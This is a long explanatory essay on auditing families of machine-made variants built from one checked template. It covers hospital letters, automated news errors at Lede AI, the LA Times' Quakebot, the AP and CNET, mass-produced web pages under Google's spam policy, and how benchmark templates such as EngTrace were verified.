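# Auditing thousands of machine-made variants of one checked template

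## Templates, variants and the errors they share

Template-based production makes many similar items, such as letters, news reports or exam questions, from a single source. A person writes or checks the source, and a machine turns it into as many items as needed. Ten thousand items cost little more than ten, so hospitals, news agencies, web publishers and developers of AI models all use the method. Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust reported in *One million letters saved and improved patient experience* that its automated system for appointment, patient and GP letters had saved it from posting more than a million letters. Nobody reads that much output in full. People check the source once, read a few of the results and release the rest. Whether this is safe depends on how errors pass from the source into the finished items.

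Suppose a hospital has to write to 10,000 patients. A clerk drafts this text and a manager approves it: "Dear [name], you have an appointment at the [clinic] on [date] at [time]. Do not eat for [hours] hours before you come. If you cannot attend, phone 555 0100." The approved text is the *template*, the human-checked source of the letters. (A template can also be a set of rules, or a program.) Each bracketed gap is a *slot*, which takes a different value in each letter. The *generator* is the code or language model that combines the template with the hospital's records. Each finished letter is a *variant*, and all 10,000 together are a *family*. The manager's approval is a template check, done once for the whole family. Reading one patient's finished letter is a variant check.

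### Three ways of making variants

The simplest generator copies values from a database into the slots of a template. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) gives an example from a football report, "$player scored for $team in the $minute minute", and lists full control over output quality as an advantage of the method. That control covers only the fixed words, all of which the hospital manager has seen. The manager has not seen the names, dates and clinics that will fill the slots.

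Wrong values of this kind led Estonia's Health Insurance Fund to suspend a pilot project in 2026. The fund had been reminding patients of their appointments three days ahead, but some of the appointment data it relied on turned out to be wrong, according to Daily Baltic's *Health fund halts appointment reminders over inaccurate data* (2026). Proofreading the reminder's wording would not have helped, so the fund worked with healthcare providers on the quality of their data.

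A language model can also rewrite a checked text. The hospital might have one reword the approved letter for each patient, more simply for some and more formally for others. In *CorpusQA* (2026), a test of how well models reason over large collections of documents, people wrote question templates and a model then paraphrased and expanded them to vary the phrasing. Whoever approved the original knows what the variants should mean, but may not have read any of the sentences that readers will receive.

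Rewording a sentence can change how much certainty it expresses. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or rewrite single sentences. They used another model, whose verdicts they had compared with those of 129 people, to judge which version expressed more confidence. When the models simplified sentences from radiology reports for patients, certainty shifted in 12.5% to 26.8% of the outputs. When they rewrote scientific findings as newspaper copy, the figure reached 75.3% for one model. In one case, a radiologist had named lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

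Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. This imbalance matters more to an auditor than the rate does. Accidental errors would tend to fall in both directions, so a lean in one direction is a systematic error that will appear in every family the generator produces.

Rewriting also loses and invents content. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) lists typical changes that include dropped numbers and method names, and invented procedures and figures presented as fact. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), models rewrote patients' accounts and added what a clinical summary "should" contain. In the audited sample, each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer to the medical question by one percentage point.

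Such changes are also harder to notice when the surrounding text has changed too. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed one expression in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly" to "exactly", and asked four language models whether the meaning had stayed the same. When one of the models had also reworded everything around the altered sentence, all four wrongly approved the change more often, by 23 to 60 percentage points.

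The remaining method is to have a model write a program that produces items and their answers. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) converted existing mathematics problems this way in *VeRA*. Their simplest example starts from a question about Alice, who has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. The model replaces the names and numbers with slots. It then writes code that picks two different names and two whole numbers, *n* and *k*, with *k* smaller than *n* and *n* below 100, and returns *n* − *k* as the answer. Each further run produces a new question and its answer with almost no computation.

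Here a program replaces the template, and no person wrote any of it. Six auditors with PhDs in science, engineering or mathematics solved a selection of the finished problems without seeing the code, so they checked variants but not their source, the reverse of the hospital manager's position. Cheng and colleagues call the benefit "correctness amortization", meaning that one validation of the program covers every question it later produces. A mistake that the validation misses can spread to those questions in the same way.

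### What a single spot check will find

Suppose the telephone number in the appointment letter is wrong. The number is part of the fixed text, so the error is in all 10,000 letters, and a reader can find it by checking any one of them. Spot checks work best on errors like this, but the reader has to know the right number. A manager who thinks the wrong number is correct will approve the template and then every letter made from it.

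A reader checking a document also needs to ask the right questions, including who will receive it. In 2015 an English hospital trust apologised for sending 850 people a leaflet about an urgent referral for symptoms that might mean cancer (The Malta Independent, *NHS apologises after 850 patients were wrongly told they might have cancer*, 2015). A firm that printed and posted the trust's appointment letters was suspected of the mistake. Every word of such a leaflet can be correct for a patient with suspicious symptoms, so someone who proofread a copy without asking who would receive it would have found nothing wrong.

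A *shared error* is any error that appears in many variants because they have a common cause. The wrong telephone number is a simple example. A *conditional error* is a shared error that appears only when a slot takes certain values, which makes it harder to find. The hospital's template contains one. Most clinics put a number in the [hours] slot, but the eye clinic requires no fasting and leaves it empty, so its patients read, "Do not eat for hours before you come." The sentence is grammatical, but it could be dangerous for a patient with diabetes. If the eye clinic accounts for 200 of the 10,000 letters, a reader who picks one letter at random has only a 2% chance of picking one with the error, even though every eye-clinic letter contains it.

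The football sentence has the same weakness. If the generator fills the $team slot with the scorer's own side, the sentence is true of ordinary goals and false of own goals. Careful programmers look in advance for values that break a template. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a program that writes questions about the numbers in a chart, including whether the two highest values add up to more than the three lowest. If the sums are equal, or the chart has fewer than five values, the program produces no question. Without those two checks, most of the questions would still be sound, and a casual reader would probably see only sound ones.

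Sometimes the condition lies outside the text. Health NZ Waikato, a New Zealand health authority, changed the format of its letters. Each letter would have looked right on a screen or flat on a desk, but the wrong address showed through the envelope window whenever the letter moved inside its envelope. The NZ Herald reported that letters from two batches went to the wrong homes before the authority stopped using window envelopes and began updating the template.

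Other errors occur independently in each variant. If a receptionist mistypes the date in one patient's letter, the other letters are unaffected. A spot check finds such an error only if it includes the affected letter, and one correct letter is almost no evidence about the others. In practice, few errors are completely independent. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, had models write texts directly from data and used another model to count the mistakes. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, averaged 1.05 errors per text when it described mobile phones, almost nine times its average of 0.12 when it described Wikidata entries. So even errors that look random in a single text can have a common cause.

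This makes a single bad letter hard to interpret. Correcting the letter is enough for a mistyped date but not for the empty fasting slot, because 199 more patients are about to receive the same instruction. The letter alone may not show which kind of error it contains, so someone has to trace the error to its cause and then find out which other letters that cause has affected.

### The arithmetic of 10,000 letters

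Two mailings can have the same average number of errors but very different risks. Suppose first that each of the 10,000 letters independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. On average, 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 letters will be wrong, with a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99). Nearly every mailing will contain between 70 and 130 bad letters. The hospital can plan for that, for instance by having another person answer the telephones.

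If the 1% chance of error applies to the template instead, there is a 99% chance that every letter is right and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are bad. The average is still 100 bad letters, although no single mailing can contain that number. The variance is 10,000² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 990,000, and the standard deviation is about 995.

Conditional errors usually fall between these extremes. Suppose the hospital has 50 clinics with 200 patients each, and each clinic's database entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The general formula for the standard deviation of the number of wrong letters is √(*N* × *m* × *p* × (1 − *p*)), where *N* is the number of letters, *p* is the chance of error, and *m* is the number of letters in each group that are either all right or all wrong. Here *N* is 10,000 and *m* is 200, so the standard deviation is about 141 letters.

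| Where the 1% risk lies | Average number of bad letters | Standard deviation | Chance that no letter is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| In each letter separately | 100 | about 10 | practically zero |
| In each of 50 clinic entries | 100 | about 141 | 61% |
| In the template as a whole | 100 | about 995 | 99% |

The last column shows why shared risk is easy to overlook. An office that has sent 20 mailings, each from a new template with a 1% chance of being wrong, has an 82% chance of never having had a failure. Its good record is accurate, but the office can learn little from it about what a failure would be like.

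How much an auditor learns from reading one letter also changes from row to row. If errors are independent, finding one clean letter leaves the expected number of bad ones at practically 100. If the whole risk lies in the template, reading one letter shows whether the other 9,999 are good or bad. Real families mix the two, and statisticians describe the mixture with the intraclass correlation, which is usually between 0 and 1 and rises as members of a family become more alike in being right or wrong.

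Cheng and colleagues had to allow for this when they reported their audit, in which experts found no errors in 209 newly generated problems. With *n* independent items and no errors, the highest error rate *p* still plausible at the 95% level satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives 1.4% for 209 items. But the 209 problems came from only 149 programs, and problems from one program share the code that computes their answers. Counting each program once raises the bound to 2.0%. The correction is small because no program supplied more than two of the problems. If all 209 had come from one program and been either all correct or all wrong, the audit would have amounted to a single observation and the bound would have been 95%.

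### The auditor's two questions

An auditor with a batch of variants must decide whether it is good enough to release and whether the next batch can go out without a new check. The statistician W. Edwards Deming drew this distinction in general terms in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975). He called a study enumerative if it leads to action on the material under study, such as paying for a shipload of ore, and analytic if it leads to action on the process that will produce future material. His test is to imagine examining all the material, which would answer the enumerative question, within the limits of the inspection method, but leave the analytic question open.

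A manager at the hospital could read all 10,000 letters in March and correctly conclude that none had errors. In April the eye clinic joins the system with an empty fasting slot, and the same template produces its first 200 dangerous letters.

Deming held that no statistical method can extrapolate beyond the conditions of a test, and that only knowledge of the subject can fill the gap. He quoted an airline's assurance that its new aircraft would have had thorough testing "under all conditions", and asked how past tests could cover all future conditions. Some generators narrow the gap. Cheng and colleagues concluded that new variants of their audited competition problems need no review. The code that picks the values stays the same, so later questions come from the same range as the audited ones. The hospital's values, however, come from its clinics, which can change them at any time. If the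 hospital has a language model reword its letters, the supplier may also replace the model.

After the airline's letter, Deming resolved to have a project's specialists specify in advance the range of conditions a test would cover, and to state that the results held only within that range. For the appointment letter, the range would be a list of clinics and fasting times, and any value outside it would need a new check.

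## Finding where one flaw can reach every variant: automated news and mass-produced web pages

An auditor who wants to state the conditions under which a template is safe first has to know every place where an error can enter. Besides the template itself, there are usually rules for choosing sentences, a data feed, a generator, publishing code and some kind of checker between the approved sentence and the story or web page a reader sees. Different people tend to maintain each part, sometimes at different companies, and quite possibly none of them knows the whole production line.

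One way to find where a flaw could reach every variant is to pick a word in a finished variant and trace what produced it. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) timed people doing this with a system written in plain Python that turned database facts into sentences. They gave two programmers 25 of its outputs, each with one randomly chosen word highlighted, and asked for the line of code responsible. In every case, deleting the line the programmer named removed the word, and each answer took 9.6 seconds on average. When a language model writes a text from scratch, no line of code produces each word, so a word can be traced only to the data, the prompt and the model.

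The auditor then asks how many variants a single flaw at each stage would touch. For automated sports reports, the answers look roughly like this:

| Stage | Example | What one flaw touches |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | A stock sentence about a close game | Every report that uses the sentence, for every customer |
| Rules | "A margin of three points or fewer is a close game" | Every report that meets the rule's condition |
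| Data feed | The final score | One game if a single value is wrong, every game if the feed's format changes |
| Generator | Code that puts team names into slots | Potentially every report |
| Publishing code | Code that adapts reports for one newspaper chain | Reports at that chain and nowhere else |
| Checker | An editor, or a program that looks for empty slots | Every error of the kind the checker misses |

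A checker rarely introduces errors, but its weaknesses matter when another stage does. In the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, for example, a faulty software update passed an automated check.

### Lede AI: a coding bug and an approved phrase

Lede AI, a small Ohio company, automated reports of high school sports. It grew out of Richland Source, a local news site with a newsroom of ten people, one full-time sports reporter and well over 20 high schools to cover. Lede AI's co-founder, Jay Allred, described the process in an interview for On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*. The results came from ScoreStream, a service where fans often record the scores. Software sorted each game into a scenario, such as a blowout, an overtime game or a fourth-quarter comeback, then filled in the slots in prewritten templates for that scenario.

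People, not a language model, wrote the text. Allred said that a person had written every word and comma in the database, another person had checked it, and it had then been checked again, so he was confident that reports from the standard data set were accurate as long as the scores were.

In mid-August 2023, Lede AI launched with Gannett, the largest newspaper company in the United States, in six or seven major markets. Readers soon mocked the results. A soccer report of 19 August in the Columbus Dispatch, a Gannett paper, opened with a sentence containing the raw slot labels WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT and LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT instead of the teams' mascots, according to Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023). A football report from the day before had described a "close encounter of the athletic kind". Gannett paused the project in every market that had used it.

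The public complaints combined two problems with different causes. The sentence in the library was sound, and Allred traced the mascot labels to custom code that his company had written for Gannett in a rush before the launch. The same code also published stories that opened with two nearly identical paragraphs. Each paragraph was correct, so any number of people could have approved both without foreseeing that a program would print one after the other.

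Allred said the mascot bug appeared in "a couple of leads" in some of the papers. If it affected only some reports, it was a conditional error, and an editor who read one clean report before the launch could have concluded that the code worked. But anyone who read the first sentence of an affected report before publication would have stopped it, and so would a program that searched for leftover slot labels. The Dispatch's published principles required staff to verify AI-generated content before using it. Axios asked Gannett whether its newsrooms had reviewed the reports and got no answer.

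A person wrote "close encounter of the athletic kind," which had been in the library for years and had nothing to do with the custom code. The software was working as its makers intended each time it used the phrase. Allred first presented the phrases as part of the Gannett launch, but the interviewer, Micah Loewinger, had searched Richland Source and found more than 140 articles from that year with this phrase or similar ones. Fifty of them had "close encounter of the winning kind" in the headline. Allred then agreed that the phrase was old.

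Two rounds of human checking did not remove the phrase, probably because the checkers did not consider the variants together. Someone who reads a phrase once, in a database, can judge whether it is grammatical and fits a close game, but neither the template nor a single variant would prompt them to consider whether it will look absurd in 50 headlines. At Richland Source, an editor could also call coaches and add to the automated briefs, and every article had a feedback form. The phrase still remained in use until strangers made fun of it.

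The mascot bug could affect only Gannett's papers, because only they used the custom code, but the phrase could appear wherever Lede AI sold its service. KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*, a CNN report, named papers in Louisville, Milwaukee, Arizona and Florida that had published similar stories, many with identical wording such as "took victory away from". To stop the phrase, Lede AI deleted it from the database, which Allred called "as simple as taking them out". Deleting it could not repair stories already online, and the Dispatch updated several of those separately. The paper added a note about "errors in coding, programming or style", from which a reader would not have known which kind a given story had contained.

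An odd sentence about football hurt nobody, but Allred himself asked what would have happened if these had been arrest reports. The same code would then have attached errors to people's names in several states at once. His guarantee also depended on the fans entering the right score, which none of the phrase-checking tested.

### The earthquake that had happened in 1925

On 21 June 2017, the Los Angeles Times published a report of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara. LAist pointed out that this is slightly larger than the 1994 Northridge earthquake, yet nobody had felt anything. A journalist at the paper had designed the program behind the report, Quakebot, which writes stories from US Geological Survey earthquake alerts. The program had worked correctly on a false alert. According to the Anchorage Daily News (2017), a software problem at the agency had turned an update about the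 1925 Santa Barbara earthquake into an alert about a new one.

The newspaper deleted an automated tweet about the earthquake and added updates to the article explaining the mistake (iMediaEthics, 2017). Checking Quakebot's wording would not have caught the mistake, because every sentence matched what the agency had sent.

The alert dated the earthquake 29 June 2025, exactly a century after the real one and eight years in the future. Newsrooms across the country had received the same email, but the date kept most of them from reacting, according to *California earthquake alarm sounded*, a news report from the time. People noticed the error that the automated system had missed. A one-line rule rejecting earthquakes dated in the future would have stopped the story, but someone would have had to anticipate such an alert to write the rule.

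The case also shows why the drawing should extend beyond the publisher's own systems. The Times controlled its template and its program, but the flaw was in a feed that it shared with every other subscriber. CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* noted that the agency's emails warned that no seismologist had reviewed them, and that false alarms were fairly common, though seldom for such large earthquakes in such populated places. The newspaper's production line treated the data as checked despite this warning.

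This trade-off is hard to avoid because an earthquake story is most useful in its first minutes. The USGS announced the false alarm on Twitter soon after the alert, posted a fuller statement within half an hour and emailed its subscribers a correction after about an hour. A newsroom that waited an hour for a possible correction before publishing would have avoided this error, but it would also have published every real earthquake story an hour late. Holding back only the alerts with impossible values has almost no downside.

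### Netflix and the share split

In July 2015, Netflix split its shares seven for one, so each new share was worth about a seventh as much as an old one. On 15 July, the first day of trading after the split, the company announced its quarterly results. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stories appear in other outlets, published an automated report with the headline "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts". Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* noted that the report compared profits of 6 cents per share with a forecast of 32 cents. Dividing 32 by seven gives about 4.6, close to the 4 cents that other outlets gave as the forecast, so Netflix had done better than expected.

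The report also wrongly gave Netflix shares as down 71% since the beginning of the year, when they had more than doubled, as Business Insider's *Humans* pointed out. The split explains this error too. A 71% fall leaves 29% of the old price, but an investor now had seven shares for each old one. Seven times 29% is 203%, or slightly more than twice the value at the start of the year.

The template behind these sentences was fine for a company whose number of shares hadn't changed, but in July 2015 it lacked a working adjustment for companies that had just split their shares. A year later the AP was still using the same pattern. Associated Press' *Netflix beats 2Q profit forecasts* compares the change in Netflix's share price with the change in the S&P 500 index in nearly the same words, and credits the software company Automated Insights and data from Zacks Investment Research.

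It is less clear where the adjustment should have taken place. The AP told Splinter that it did not yet know the source of the error. The feed may have supplied old figures, or the software may have compared old figures with new ones without converting them. Both would produce the same two sentences. The auditor does not need to know which happened before adding a rule that holds back any report on a company with a recent split, because that rule would have caught the problem either way.

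Random reading is bad at finding conditional errors like this one. The AP was generating up to 3,700 automated earnings reports a quarter. If ten of the companies had just split their shares, a person who read 50 reports at random would have had about a 13% chance of seeing even one of the ten. Someone who listed unusual corporate events and looked up a report for each would have found the error at once.

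Lou Ferrara, an AP vice president, defended the system, telling Splinter that automation had "significantly" reduced errors in earnings stories and that if the software had pulled in wrong numbers, that was "no different than when a human makes an error". He may well be right about the average, but the comparison leaves out how errors spread. AP reporter Liedtke also made a mistake about the Netflix split that day, wrongly putting it in the previous week, as he acknowledged in *Correction*. His story had the right earnings comparison, two cents per share above the forecasts (Associated Press' *Netflix delivers strong 2Q with 3.3 million more customers* (2015)), and his mistake was confined to that story and its copies. A missing adjustment in the software would cause another error the next time a company split its shares.

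### CNET: no template to correct

The technology site CNET began publishing finance articles written by a language model in November 2022, and by January it was correcting them. An article on compound interest gave the first-year earnings on a $10,000 deposit at 3% as $10,300 instead of $300. The Washington Post's *A news site used AI to write articles* (2023) contrasted CNET's method with the AP's, which it compared to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill the blanks in a prewritten story.

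CNET's figure of $10,300 was the correct balance after a year, but the article called it earnings. A template for savings articles with the same mistake would repeat it in every article, but one careful reader could find it and one edit to the template could remove it. The language model had no stored sentence to edit, so CNET and its sister site Bankrate had to review all their AI-assisted articles, dozens of them, and put notices on several during the review.

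CNET had stated that an editor "thoroughly edited and fact-checked" the articles. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that if this was true, the failure was primarily editorial, and wondered whether the text's authoritative tone had made the editors less careful. If it had, the editing was also a shared cause of errors across the articles, because editors who trust confident prose will be too lenient with every article the model writes.

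### Four ways for a text to be wrong

Researchers call the automatic writing of text from records *data-to-text generation*. The term covers Quakebot, the AP's earnings reports and a language model asked to describe a table. A reader can check each statement against the data the generator received. In recent studies, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025, *FreshTab*) and Song and colleagues both sorted errors into "incorrect", "not checkable", "misleading" and "other". Omissions need a separate check, because a reader who marks errors in a text has nothing to mark where a fact is missing.

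Take a match that Northfield won 2–1 after trailing 0–1 at half-time:

- "Northfield won 3–1" is incorrect, because it contradicts the data.
- "Northfield won in front of a noisy crowd" is not checkable. It may be true, but the data contain nothing about the crowd.
- "Southgate led at half-time", as the headline of the whole report, is misleading. The statement is true and leaves readers with the wrong idea of who won.
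- A report without the final score has an omission, even if all its sentences are true.

Errors in real outputs can be subtler. In one output that Onderková and colleagues examined, a model wrote that the film *Bird* had won the most awards at a festival. The table listed only *Bird*'s awards, so it could not support the comparison. Another output ranked Myanmar second in the number of people missing after an earthquake, but the same sentence gave Myanmar a number equal to the total for all countries.

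Some of these categories are harder to apply consistently than others. Three people who annotated texts for Song and colleagues agreed well on incorrect facts, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed much less on the misleading and uncheckable categories, where some scores were negative. A figure such as "2% misleading" in an audit may therefore reflect one reader's personal judgment. Replacing the reader with a language model does not solve this problem, because Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs as Span Annotators* that models agree only moderately with people when marking errors.

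The errors to expect depend on whether a template or a language model produced the text. A template can easily state a wrong number or compare two numbers that do not belong together, but it can mention a noisy crowd only if a person wrote that detail into it. A language model can make the same errors with numbers and can also add facts that nobody supplied. This is why *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of the field, still rates rules and templates as the most reliable way to produce text that nobody will edit.

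### How often each kind of system errs

Lango and Dušek tested that view with a rule-based system built by five AI agents, each a language model with its own role. The agents designed, wrote and tested Python code to produce the text, and the code then ran without any model. Six language-technology experts examined the code's output for 100 sets of facts, along with text that a language model, Llama 3.3, had written directly from the same facts. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, had earlier made a similar comparison on 75 sets of facts, using rules written by an older model, Llama 3. A major hallucination here is a stated fact that the data do not support.

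| Test | How the text was made | Major hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lango and Dušek, 100 texts | Rules written by agents using GPT-4.1 | 0% | 6% |
| Lango and Dušek, 100 texts | Directly by Llama 3.3 | 5% | 6% |
| Warczyński and colleagues, 75 texts | Rules written by Llama 3 | 13% | 8% |
| Warczyński and colleagues, 75 texts | Directly by Llama 3 | 7% | 7% |

Rules do not guarantee accuracy, because they repeat whatever their writer put into them, and here the writer was a language model. Warczyński and colleagues suspected that errors had accumulated, because some of their rules came from example texts that a model had invented, and some of those examples may already have contained false statements. The difference between 13% and 7% is about five texts, which chance could explain. Zero in 100 does not rule out errors either. Even if the texts were independent, a true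 rate of just under 3% would produce a clean sample one time in 20.

The rule-based systems had a clearer advantage in repairs. An experienced programmer fixed five hallucinations in the code written by Llama 3, taking three minutes each on average. In the later study, programmers repaired the rules behind all the omissions the experts had found, almost always within five minutes. Such a repair applies to every future text that uses the rule. When a model writes the text directly, a person can correct a finished text faster, but the next one may contain the same error.

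Lango and Dušek also found that their code ran without crashing on the standard test set, but some of the programs stopped with an error on other collections with differently formatted dates. A crash is at least visible, so it is less dangerous than a program that silently reads 03/04 as 3 April when the new supplier means 4 March.

Newer and larger models make far fewer mistakes when the task is simple. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, had nine freely available models turn between one and nine facts into a sentence or a few. They found the errors with another model, whose scores they had compared with human ones. In the two largest models, each type of error appeared in roughly 0.3% to 1.3% of the texts. At those rates, a run of 10,000 variants would include about 30 to 130 texts with each type of error. Up to 35%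 of the small models' texts, depending on the data, were in the wrong language or repeated the raw input.

Some of the texts were also built on deliberately false data, to test whether models would "correct" facts that contradicted what they had learned. The average effect was only about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, but some individual cases were striking. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. The same behaviour would be harmful with fresh data. If a league moved a traditional Saturday fixture to Sunday, for example, a model could wrongly report Saturday because of what it had learned from past seasons.

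Statements about a whole table are harder to get right than statements about single facts. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, asked four models for sentences such as "most people over 70 are self-employed or retired". Each table had 15 rows. A program then counted the rows to check whether each statement was true, with "most" meaning more than half. At least 99.5% of the statements used only people, categories and values from the table. But only 48.7% of the statements by the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were true, compared with 90% or more for OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. An auditor who checked only that every name and number in a variant appears in the data would have passed nearly all the false statements.

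Longer texts leave more room for mistakes. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which small open models wrote weather reports, hockey summaries and other texts, and 76% to 86% of the texts contained at least one error. In their own tests with GPT-4.1, the average was 0.37 errors per hockey summary and 0.76 per weather forecast. None of the generators in these studies is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the figures are more useful for comparing tasks than for predicting what a current system will do. The studies also count errors differently, and a rate per statement is not a substitute for a rate per article. Neither rate is enough to tell whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated in one rule or one type of table, which requires sorting them by cause.

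### Web pages made in bulk

News agencies have editors and correction policies, but many other websites use the same method without them. A travel site may have a table of 5,000 cities with columns for population, average rent and climate. Its owner writes one template, "What it costs to live in [city]", and code creates a page for every row, including the heading, the text and the links to nearby cities. Web specialists call such pages *programmatic*. If the rents for one country are in the wrong currency, the pages for all its cities are wrong, while those for other countries look fine.

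Practical Ecommerce's *Google Spam Policies, Explained* lists ways to mass-produce pages without a template, taken from Google's examples of abuse. They include using generative AI, copying from news feeds or search results, and combining material from several sources. Copying and combining can spread an error beyond one site. If ten sites take their rent figures from the same source, the figures will agree, and a fact-checker may count them as ten independent confirmations.

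Language models now write or help to write a good part of the new web. TechRadar's *The death of the human web?* reports on a Pew Research Center study in which automated tools found signs of AI authorship in 9.6% of 10,000 sampled pages, and in 35% of the pages published since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. These percentages depend on the accuracy of the detection tools. They include pages that a person checked line by line, and they don't measure how many pages contain false statements.

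The US newspaper group McClatchy has an AI tool, the Content Scaling Agent, that rewrites its journalists' stories into versions for different audiences. A negotiator for the company had assured the union at the Sacramento Bee that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026, the Bee used it for an article about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women who had accused him, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026). Evening roundups made with the tool had also confused days of the week.

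In this case, reporters had produced the source article through ordinary reporting, and they also reviewed the variant, as company policy required. They were probably the best-informed checkers available. They missed the error, perhaps because they knew which person had had which experience and read the sentence as they would have meant it. The paper removed the line without publishing a correction. A McClatchy executive described the problem more mildly, as a statement that did not make clear which of four anonymous witnesses it came from. On either account, the tool had weakened the attribution of a statement, and a check for new names or numbers would not have revealed that.

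### What Google's policy tests

The best-known outside check on mass-produced pages is Google's spam policy. In March 2024, Google introduced a rule against *scaled content abuse*, which it defined as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users (*What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024). The typical case is a large amount of unoriginal content with little or no value. An earlier policy covered automatically generated content, while the new one applies whether software, people or both make the pages. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) still described the rule in those terms in October 2026.

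So the policy also applies to pages written by people, and using a language model does not by itself violate it. Google says that AI can be useful for research and for adding structure to original content, but that generating many pages without adding value for users may violate the policy. It refers site owners to its guidelines for quality raters, the people who assess search results. Those guidelines cover pages made with little effort, originality or added value.

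Google's definition of abuse depends on the purpose and value of pages and does not mention accuracy. Because false pages help no one, a policy about helping users can indirectly cover a site that does not care whether its pages are true, but it does not cover honest mistakes well. Suppose a pharmacy publishes 300 useful pages on how to take common medicines, and one faulty unit label makes them all give doses in grams instead of milligrams. The error is dangerous, but it does not change the pharmacy's purpose, which was to help patients. By contrast, a site that copies correct population figures into 50,000 otherwise empty pages purely to attract searches fits the definition.

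The same distinction applies to a dispute about newspapers. CJR reported in the same column that Judd Legum, an independent journalist, had found that the sites of Advance Local, a US newspaper owner, published more than 17,000 articles promoting gambling in less than five years. Very similar pieces appeared at several of its papers. The company defended the writers as journalists. Legum's complaint was that the articles were advertising in the form of news, and it would stand even if their bonus offers and match details were correct.

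Google enforces the policy partly through updates to its automated systems. It announced one in August 2026 (Schwartz (2026), in *Google August 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*) and another in September (Schwartz (2026), in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*). The August update seemed to focus on mass-generated AI pages, according to Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*. The search consultant Glenn Gabe also referred to programmatic content in the title of his four case studies of that update (Gabe (2026), in *The August 2026 Google Spam Update*).

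Site owners cannot rely on these updates as an audit, because a page can keep its place in the results without anyone having checked its facts. Schwartz also warned that any update may do collateral damage to sites that do not spam. A sudden loss of visitors is a reason to look at the pages, but it does not show the owner of the travel site that one country's rents are in the wrong currency. The owner has to check the relevant column in the table of cities to find that error.

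## Verifying the template once

The owner of the travel site can check one column of rents instead of reading 5,000 pages, because the code copies every rent into its page in the same way. More generally, if fixed rules turn a template into its variants, whatever a checker establishes about the template and the rules holds for every variant, including those nobody has produced yet. Checking the template also allows more care, since a checker with one working day can question every word of it but would have only about a minute for each of 500 letters.

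K, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) applied this argument to translation in *Multilingual CheckList*. They started from English templates such as "{CITY} is beautiful", which programmers fill with many values to test language software. If a machine translated all the filled-in sentences into Hindi, a person would have to check every translation. They instead wrote a program that inferred Hindi templates from the translated sentences, and native speakers then corrected those templates. One English template could need several Hindi ones, for example because of grammatical gender.

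When K and colleagues measured how good the uncorrected templates were, they assumed that any template a person had written or corrected was right. An auditor cannot assume this. Two later projects that generate test problems for AI models, EngTrace and VeRA, reported enough about their checks to show what such checks catch.

### How EngTrace certified its templates

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 150 templates, 30 in each of five branches of engineering. Each template is an expert-written Python program that picks values, computes the answer and writes the question and a full worked solution. One template generates questions about the peak flow of storm water from a piece of land, using the formula *Q* = *C* × *i* × *A* / 360, where *C* is a runoff coefficient for the type of land, *i* is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and *A* is the area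 in hectares. With *C* = 0.6, *i* = 50 and *A* = 12, the flow is 1 cubic metre per second.

First, a program ran every template with 500 random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. For each seed, the template had to run without an error, produce the same problem when rerun with the same seed, follow the format, and print only correct arithmetic. All 150 templates passed.

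Running the template 500 times is a good way to expose conditional errors that the program can recognise. If a fault appears in 1% of variants, the chance that all 500 runs miss it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. For a fault in one variant in 1,000, the chance is 61%. But the arithmetic check tests only whether each result follows from the numbers printed beside it. If the storm-water template contained 350 instead of 360, the solution would read 0.6 × 50 × 12 / 350 = 1.03. The arithmetic is correct, so all 500 runs would pass the check despite the wrong divisor.

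Three LLM judges (large language models used to decide whether an item is correct) then read each template's code and three of its problems. They scored physical plausibility, mathematical correctness and clarity, and flagged 24 templates. Gull and colleagues looked into the judges' 45 specific complaints and found 34 justified. After revisions, the judges passed 147 templates and still disagreed about the other three.

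Three human experts for each branch reviewed the templates last. They did not see the judges' results or discuss a template until all three had submitted their decisions. For every template, an expert first solved one problem by hand, and the software revealed the worked solution only after the expert had entered an answer. If the two answers differed by more than 1%, the expert had to find out which was right. The expert could then read the code and four more problems before approving or rejecting the template, and had to give a written reason for a rejection.

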